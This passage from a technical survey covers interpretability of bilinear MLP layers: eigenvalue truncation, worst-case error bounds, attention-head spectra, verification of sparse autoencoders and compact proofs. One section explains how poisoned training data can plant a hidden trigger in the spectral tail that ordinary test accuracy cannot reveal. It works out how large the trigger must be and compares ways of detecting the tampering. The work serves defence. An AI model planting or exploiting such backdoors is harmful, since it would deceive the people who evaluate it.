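On some algebraic tasks, the exact answer has a spectrum that doesn't decay. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add and multiply two numbers a and b modulo 97. For each possible answer k, they recorded the network's score for every pair (a, b) in a 97 × 97 table. They call this table an interaction matrix, but its rows and columns stand for input numbers, whereas those of Q stand for input coordinates.

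The exact table for addition has a 1 where a + b equals k modulo 97 and 0 elsewhere. It has a single 1 in each row and column, so all 97 singular values equal 1. For multiplication with k ≠ 0, 96 of the 97 singular values equal 1, although Nema and colleagues describe the true operator as relatively low-rank.

A network can get every answer right without learning these tables. For example, the scores cos(2π(a + b − k)/97) are highest for the correct k, but the table for each k has rank 2, because the cosine of a sum is a difference of two products. Two networks that are right on all 9,409 possible inputs can therefore have tables of rank 2 and rank 97, so perfect accuracy doesn't determine the spectrum.

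Nema and colleagues report that architectures with multiplicative interactions recover the true operators, unlike networks that apply a fixed function to each hidden unit. For addition, they measure recovery by how evenly the table's energy is spread over the 97 frequencies, with a uniform spread as the ideal. By this measure, a bilinear network that learns the task perfectly has a flat spectrum.

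They also derive how the eigenvalues grow during training. They factor Q into a product of two matrices and minimise its squared distance from a target by gradient descent with very small steps. If the weights start small, each component of the target develops independently. When the two factors also start out balanced, a component of current size c and target size s follows

dc/dt = 2c(s − c)

Large components therefore appear first. If all components start at 0.001, one with target size 1 reaches half its final size at time 3.5, and one with target size 0.1 does so at time 23. At time 10, their sizes are about 1 and 0.007, a ratio of about 145, compared with a target ratio of 10. If training stops early, the network can therefore have a steeper spectrum than its task requires. The derivation assumes a loss that compares Q with the target directly, which the usual classification loss doesn't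 do.

The blog post *Bilinear MLPs for Single-Cell Analysis* describes a bilinear model that classifies cell types in the developing mouse pancreas from the activity levels of 10,000 genes. It reached about 90% accuracy on validation data. For insulin-producing beta cells, the first eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and its eigenvector picked out known marker genes.

This result may come from an error in the method. The post's formulas multiply the output matrix P into both W and V before taking the elementwise product, which changes the function the layer computes. Each output then behaves like a single hidden unit, whose interaction matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the network learned. When the two weight vectors point in similar directions, one eigenvalue is much larger than the other in absolute value. At a cosine of 0.6, for example, the ratio is four. The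 correct matrix could have up to 128 positive and 128 negative eigenvalues, one of each per hidden unit. If the code follows the formulas, the plot doesn't show the spectrum of the trained layer.

### Standard language models

None of these results comes from a widely used language model, since bilinear layers are an unconventional design choice, as *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) notes. Tarasov and colleagues found only a few works that directly analyse the multilinear structure of language models.

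Other parts of standard models give indirect evidence, and much of it points to higher ranks. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) trained autoencoders whose features are polynomials in a language model's activations. It found that multidimensional structures are common, and that different training runs agreed on the subspace but not on the individual directions within it. An output that detects such a structure needs several eigenvectors. For example, the output x₁² + x₂², which can detect points on a circle in a plane, has two equal eigenvalues, so the choice of eigenvectors within the plane is arbitrary.

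The largest survey of spectra in pretrained models is O'Desky's *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* (2026), which covers 9,512 attention heads in fourteen language models, including GPT-2 and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each head uses a bilinear form xᵀLy to score how much one position should draw on another, where x and y are the activations at the two positions. The rank of L is at most the head dimension, which is 64, 80 or 128 in these models.

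Because x and y are different vectors, the antisymmetric part of L affects the score, so one has to truncate L by its singular values. Keeping the k largest gives a worst-case error over unit vectors x and y equal to the (k+1)th largest singular value.

O'Desky summarises each matrix with a profile of four numbers that add up to one. The first is the share of the squared norm in the antisymmetric part, and the others describe how closely the positive and negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part match each other in size. In thirteen of the fourteen models, the profiles are close to those of rank-one matrices.

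The matrices themselves are far from rank one, as O'Desky notes. A rank-one matrix uvᵀ with u and v orthogonal has the profile (½, ½, 0, 0), and so does the sum of fifty such matrices built from a hundred mutually orthogonal vectors. Randomly initialised heads also have profiles close to it.

O'Desky measures rank with the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the squared singular values, divided by the sum of their fourth powers. It can't exceed the effective rank. The median head has a participation ratio of 48.5, and fewer than 1% of heads are below 2.

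For a head with a participation ratio of 48.5, the largest singular value holds at most 14% of the energy. If the head's dimension is 128 or less, at least 47 of its singular values must exceed 10% of the largest one, whatever the shape of the spectrum. Reducing the worst-case error to 10% of the largest output therefore requires keeping at least 47 singular values.

The spectra that O'Desky reports for the symmetric parts also have a shape poorly suited to truncation. The nonzero eigenvalues form two humps, one on each side of zero, and in 94% of heads neither fitted hump peaks at zero. Most eigenvalues in these heads are therefore of middling size, whereas truncation works best when a few are large and the rest are negligible.

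Results for attention heads may not carry over to bilinear MLPs. A head has to fit its computation into 64 to 128 dimensions, so training could lead it to use all of them. An MLP layer is much wider, so the interaction matrix for one of its outputs could still have a few dominant eigenvalues.

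## When a few eigenvectors are a faithful global description

A faithful global description of a layer is a simplified account whose error stays below a stated tolerance on every input in a stated set. The argument that a few eigenvectors can provide one has four premises:

1. The eigendecomposition reproduces the layer's output exactly, so discarding eigenvectors is the only source of error.
2. The worst-case error after truncation is small on the stated inputs.
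3. That error is small compared with the differences in output that affect the rest of the network.
4. The kept eigenvectors are few, and people understand what they respond to.

A truncation that fails only the last premise is still a good compression of the layer, but one that fails the second or third is worse than no explanation, because it looks complete and is wrong on untested inputs.

### What the exact decomposition leaves out

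The decomposition is exact for one bilinear layer and one output direction u, but it doesn't cover attention, normalisation or later layers. Pearce and colleagues note that their method is also limited in deep models because the output directions come from sparse autoencoders, which depend on a dataset. The analysis of the weights then covers only the output directions found using that data.

The bound holds wherever u comes from, and it also holds for the activations of autoencoder features. A feature's activation is max(0, z), where z is the layer's output along u plus a constant. Taking the maximum with 0 never increases the difference between two values, so the truncated matrix gives the activation to within |λₖ₊₁| on unit inputs, the same bound as for the output.

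The remaining problem is that if the autoencoder missed a feature that later layers use, nobody has computed that feature's interaction matrix. The bound on the layer's whole error vector avoids this problem, but it requires keeping enough eigenvectors for every output direction, including those that no one cares about.

### A trigger in the spectral tail

A hidden trigger is a hard test for any claim about a network's behavior on all inputs. Suppose someone has tampered with a digit classifier's training data so that the network answers 9 whenever a certain pattern appears. Let D(x) be the score for 9 minus the score for the correct digit, and suppose the pattern is a unit eigenvector t of the interaction matrix for D. Its eigenvalue τ is positive but small enough that truncation drops t.

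On a unit input, the dropped term τ(t·x)² lies between 0 and τ. If τ = 0.01 is the largest absolute eigenvalue in the tail, the trigger can't raise D by more than 0.01. Whenever the truncated layer scores the correct digit higher by more than 0.01, the full layer also scores it higher.

Test accuracy cannot show this if clean images have no component along t, because the dropped term is then zero on all of them, whether τ is 0.01 or 10. Seddik and Seddik (2026) show in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* that, in a model with a single quadratic unit, tampered data can add a small term along the trigger while leaving accuracy on clean inputs unchanged to first order.

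Longer inputs weaken the guarantee. Let x be a clean unit input orthogonal to t, on which the correct digit leads by m. Adding αt to x raises D by τα², so the network answers 9 once

α > √(m/τ)

For m = 0.3 and τ = 0.01, the trigger has to be about 5.5 times as long as the clean input. For m = 0.002, it only has to be 0.45 times as long. The smaller m is realistic in 512 dimensions, where a top eigenvalue of 1 gives outputs of about that size on random unit inputs. Normalising the input doesn't change these ratios, because it multiplies the lead and the trigger's contribution by the same factor.

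A guarantee therefore needs a maximum length for the change to the input, and in images the range of pixel values limits that length. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, painting 12 pixels black moves an image by a Euclidean distance of at most √12 ≈ 3.5.

The same bound holds if the trigger is a mixture of several discarded eigenvectors, because the bound covers every discarded direction. If the trigger overlaps with the kept eigenvectors, the truncated layer reproduces that part of its effect. We can therefore bound the truncated layer's error without knowing the trigger. By contrast, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) requires full access to the trigger to trace backdoors in image models to directions in their activations.

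### Replacing the worst case with an average

A weaker standard requires only a small average error, and how much weaker it is depends on which inputs the average covers. An average over clean images misses the trigger completely, as test accuracy does. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues average over inputs whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, which vary equally in every direction. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine similarity between two networks' outputs, with inner products averaged over these inputs. It can be computed from the weights alone, and it equals 1 only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's.

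The same average gives the mean squared error of a truncation. The components gᵢ of such an input along the eigenvectors are again independent standard normal numbers, so the error is Σ_{i>k} λᵢgᵢ². Inserting the averages of gᵢ⁴ and gᵢ²gⱼ² used earlier, 3 and 1, gives

mean of e(x)² = 3 Σ λᵢ² + Σ_{i≠j} λᵢλⱼ = 2 Σ λᵢ² + (Σ λᵢ)²

where all the sums run over the discarded eigenvalues. The mean squared error is twice the tail energy plus the square of the tail's trace, which is the formula for random unit inputs without the division by d(d + 2). Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive a formula for polynomials of any degree, and for degree two it reduces to this one.

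The mean squared error over Gaussian inputs, unlike an average over clean images, bounds the worst-case error. The mean squared error is at least 2λₖ₊₁², so the worst-case error on unit inputs, |λₖ₊₁|, is at most the root-mean-square error divided by √2. But Gaussian inputs have length about √d, where the worst-case error is d times larger. If a layer with 512 inputs drops a single eigenvalue λ, the root-mean-square error is √3|λ|, while the worst-case error at length √512 is 512|λ|, about 300 times as much.

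The two standards can also rank descriptions in opposite orders, as in the following examples with d = 512.

| Kept eigenvalues | Discarded eigenvalues | Tensor similarity of full and truncated layer | Worst-case error, as a share of the largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 511 of 0.01 | 0.75 | 1% |
| 1 and −1 | One of 0.1, the rest zero | 0.996 | 10% |

In the first layer, the many small terms all have the same sign, so they add up on a typical input. In the second layer, the error is confined to one direction, so it barely changes the average error, but a trigger could exploit it.

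Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested their measure on the house-number classifier with the planted black diamond. The network had a linear embedding of width 128, one bilinear layer with 256 hidden units, and no biases. In the tampering phase, a tenth of the training images had the diamond and the label 9. They saved copies of the network before and after this phase and compared every pair. For each measure, they report the average similarity within the before and after groups minus the average similarity between them, so a larger number means the measure separates the two groups more clearly.

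| What the measure compares | Within-group minus between-group similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all ten scores | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gives the clearest signal, but it requires knowing the trigger. Among the measures that don't need the trigger, tensor similarity for the score of 9 is the best, and it also locates the change in the right output. The measures have different natural ranges, so the ratios between these numbers don't mean much.

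The experiment also requires a clean copy of the network, which someone who receives a finished model may not have. A truncation bound can be computed without a second network, because it compares the layer with its own truncated eigendecomposition.

The researchers say their experiments give stronger evidence that something changed than of which components changed it. In a one-layer network, an eigendecomposition could fill part of this gap. We can subtract the interaction matrix for the score of 9 before the tampering from the one after it, with both in pixel coordinates. The eigenvector of the difference with the largest absolute eigenvalue is the unit-length image on which the score changed most. If the diamond accounts for most of the change, it should be visible in that image, although ordinary further training also changes the matrix.

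### Worst-case checks of autoencoder replacements

Sparse autoencoders are the most common simplified models of standard language models, and researchers usually measure their errors on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead computed worst-case errors for sparse autoencoders and for transcoders, which use sparse features to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Most of their results are for GPT-2.

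For each test sentence, they collected the activations its paraphrases produce at a given layer and took the smallest box containing them. They then looked for the smallest δ such that no coordinate of the replacement's output differs from the original's by more than δ anywhere in the box. Finding δ exactly is usually infeasible, so they bounded it from both sides. Searching for inputs that produce large differences gives a lower bound, and a program that encloses all possible outputs in a simple geometric shape gives a guaranteed upper bound.

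At layer 1, they could certify a δ below 1 for the autoencoder on a typical sentence, and adversarial changes to the sentence moved the model's own activations by similar amounts. In later layers, δ grew so large that they doubt the features still support meaningful interpretation. The lower bound on δ rose along with the upper bound, so loose verification doesn't fully explain the growth. Transcoders generally did worse than autoencoders, as expected, because they have to imitate a computation and not just copy their input.

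The guarantees also weaken quickly as the box grows. For the layer 6 autoencoder, the median certified δ was 11 when each coordinate could vary by 0.01, 68 at 0.05 and 320 at 0.1.

Ladner and Althoff reduced the certified δ at layer 6 by about 90% by retraining the autoencoder with a loss that penalises the size of the enclosed error. The retrained autoencoder used 14 features on an average input instead of 74. It reconstructed clean sentences slightly worse, and its certified error for the smallest box (variation of 0.01) was nearly three times the original's. Its features were hardly more stable. Of the 20 strongest features on a clean sentence, only two or three provably stayed among the strongest throughout the box. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, because replacing one word with a synonym already changes its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

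Truncating a bilinear layer gives a much stronger guarantee than Ladner and Althoff's method. The eigenvalue bound is exact, and it holds for all inputs up to a given norm instead of only those near one sentence. It also takes one eigendecomposition per output, while their method took a median of 1.4 minutes for each sentence and layer. However, their method applies to models that people actually use. A truncation is already the best symmetric approximation of its rank, so the only ways to reduce its error are to keep more eigenvectors, add a constant, or retrain the layer itself.

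Neither approach covers a whole language model yet. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately and checking that its possible outputs fit inside the next block's input box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their boxes are still about five times too small.

### Small compared with what

Even a worst-case error of 1% of the layer's largest output can exceed what the top eigenvector contributes on a typical input. With 512 input dimensions, the bound guarantees that the error is no larger than this contribution on only about 2.4% of randomly oriented inputs.

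To rule this out on half of the inputs, the largest discarded eigenvalue would have to be below 0.0009, and for 90% of them, below 0.00003. Real inputs probably align with the top eigenvectors more often than random ones do. The requirement also depends on the output. A rarely active language-model feature may need a guarantee only on the few inputs where its output is large, whereas a digit classifier has to classify every image.

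Before the work on bilinear layers, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove how accurate a network is with less computation than testing every input. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. Their proofs assume that every part of the network the explanation doesn't cover takes the value that hurts accuracy most. This method, which they call pessimal ablation, is the same idea as the worst-case error of a truncation.

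| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run all inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking every triple of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also use low-rank approximations of two matrices | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, but bound the leftovers with singular values alone | 2²² | 0.0003% |

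The matrix that sets the attention from one number to another was almost exactly rank one. Its largest singular value was about 7,800 and the next about 13, so on unit vectors a rank-one approximation is off by at most 0.2% of the matrix's largest output. But the proof guaranteed only 28% accuracy when it approximated just this matrix and bounded the remainder with singular values alone.

The reported figures suggest why. The network finds the maximum by attending more to larger numbers, and increasing a number by one adds about 7 to its attention score (before the usual scaling). The leftover matrix can change the difference between two scores by up to 13 × √2 ≈ 18, so the singular-value bound guarantees that the larger number gets more attention only if the numbers differ by at least three. The top singular value is large because it adds up contributions from all 64 rows and columns, but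 the task depends on differences between neighbouring entries. A bound on the largest difference within a row raised the guarantee from 28% to 67.5%.

Gross and colleagues also found that worst-case error bounds compound. The attention matrix is a product of several weight matrices. When they approximated three of these separately, each by a rank-one matrix, the worst-case bound on the product's error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't accumulate in practice.

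This problem arises in a stack of layers but not in a single bilinear layer, where we compute the interaction matrix exactly from W, V and P before truncating it.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations in general, because a simpler explanation gives a shorter proof and a more accurate one gives a tighter bound. For one output of a bilinear layer, the eigenvalues, sorted by absolute value, give the whole trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. The number of eigenvectors kept measures the description's length, and the largest absolute eigenvalue discarded is its worst-case error.

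### Whether the kept eigenvectors mean anything

A description with a small error can still be hard to understand. Pearce and colleagues warn that each eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning, and they expect the orthogonality requirement to make eigenvectors harder to interpret when the spectrum has high rank.

The orthogonality problem appears with just two features. Suppose a layer computes (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6. Its eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, so neither eigenvector points along a or b. If a detects curved strokes and b detects strokes near the top of the image, the first eigenvector responds to the sum of the two features and the second to their difference.

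The layer's function can't settle which reading is right. For any angle φ,

(a·x)² + (b·x)² = ((cos φ a + sin φ b)·x)² + ((cos φ b − sin φ a)·x)²

so infinitely many pairs of directions describe the same output. The eigenvectors are the pair that happens to be orthogonal. Anyone who prefers a and b needs evidence from outside this matrix, such as which directions earlier layers write to.

Pearce and colleagues needed such evidence for their negation feature. They interpreted its two main eigenvectors by comparing them with directions whose meaning they already knew, including the layer's input for the word "not" and the difference between the output vectors for "bad" and "good". Each eigenvector mixed negation with sentiment.

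A small change in the function can also change the eigenvectors a lot. If a matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.99, adding 0.005 to both off-diagonal entries in its eigenvector coordinates changes the output on any unit input by at most 0.005, but rotates the eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees. Two training runs could therefore compute nearly the same function and produce quite different pictures of the eigenvectors.

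One reply is to interpret the subspace that the kept eigenvectors span instead of each eigenvector. The subspace is often better determined, and if it has only two or three dimensions, one can plot the layer's output over all of it. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* shows some multidimensional features in the language model Qwen 3.5. One responds to words related to the United States, and its activations form clusters spread over three eigenvectors. Another responds positively to "for example" and "for instance" and negatively to "for" in other contexts. The researchers picked these examples by hand, and the features describe the model's activations, not the weights of a bilinear layer. Still, they suggest that a meaningful feature may often span more than one eigenvector. Plots are much less helpful beyond three dimensions, so this approach works best where the spectrum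 decays fast.

If the hidden trigger's direction is a mixture of several kept eigenvectors that also contribute to the layer's legitimate behavior, the truncated layer reproduces the trigger's effect exactly, but a person looking at the eigenvectors one by one may still not notice the trigger.

Another reply is to give up orthogonality. Pearce and colleagues suggest using sparse dictionary learning to split the layer's tensor into directions that are easier to interpret. This still allows a guarantee, because for any proposed description with a symmetric matrix B, the worst-case error on unit inputs is the largest absolute eigenvalue of Q − B, which is as easy to compute as before. If B has rank k, this error is at least |λₖ₊₁|, and any excess is accuracy given up for a more readable description. In the example with a and b, the worst-case error is 0.4 if we keep the first eigenvector, 1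 if we keep only the feature a, and 0 if we keep both a and b.
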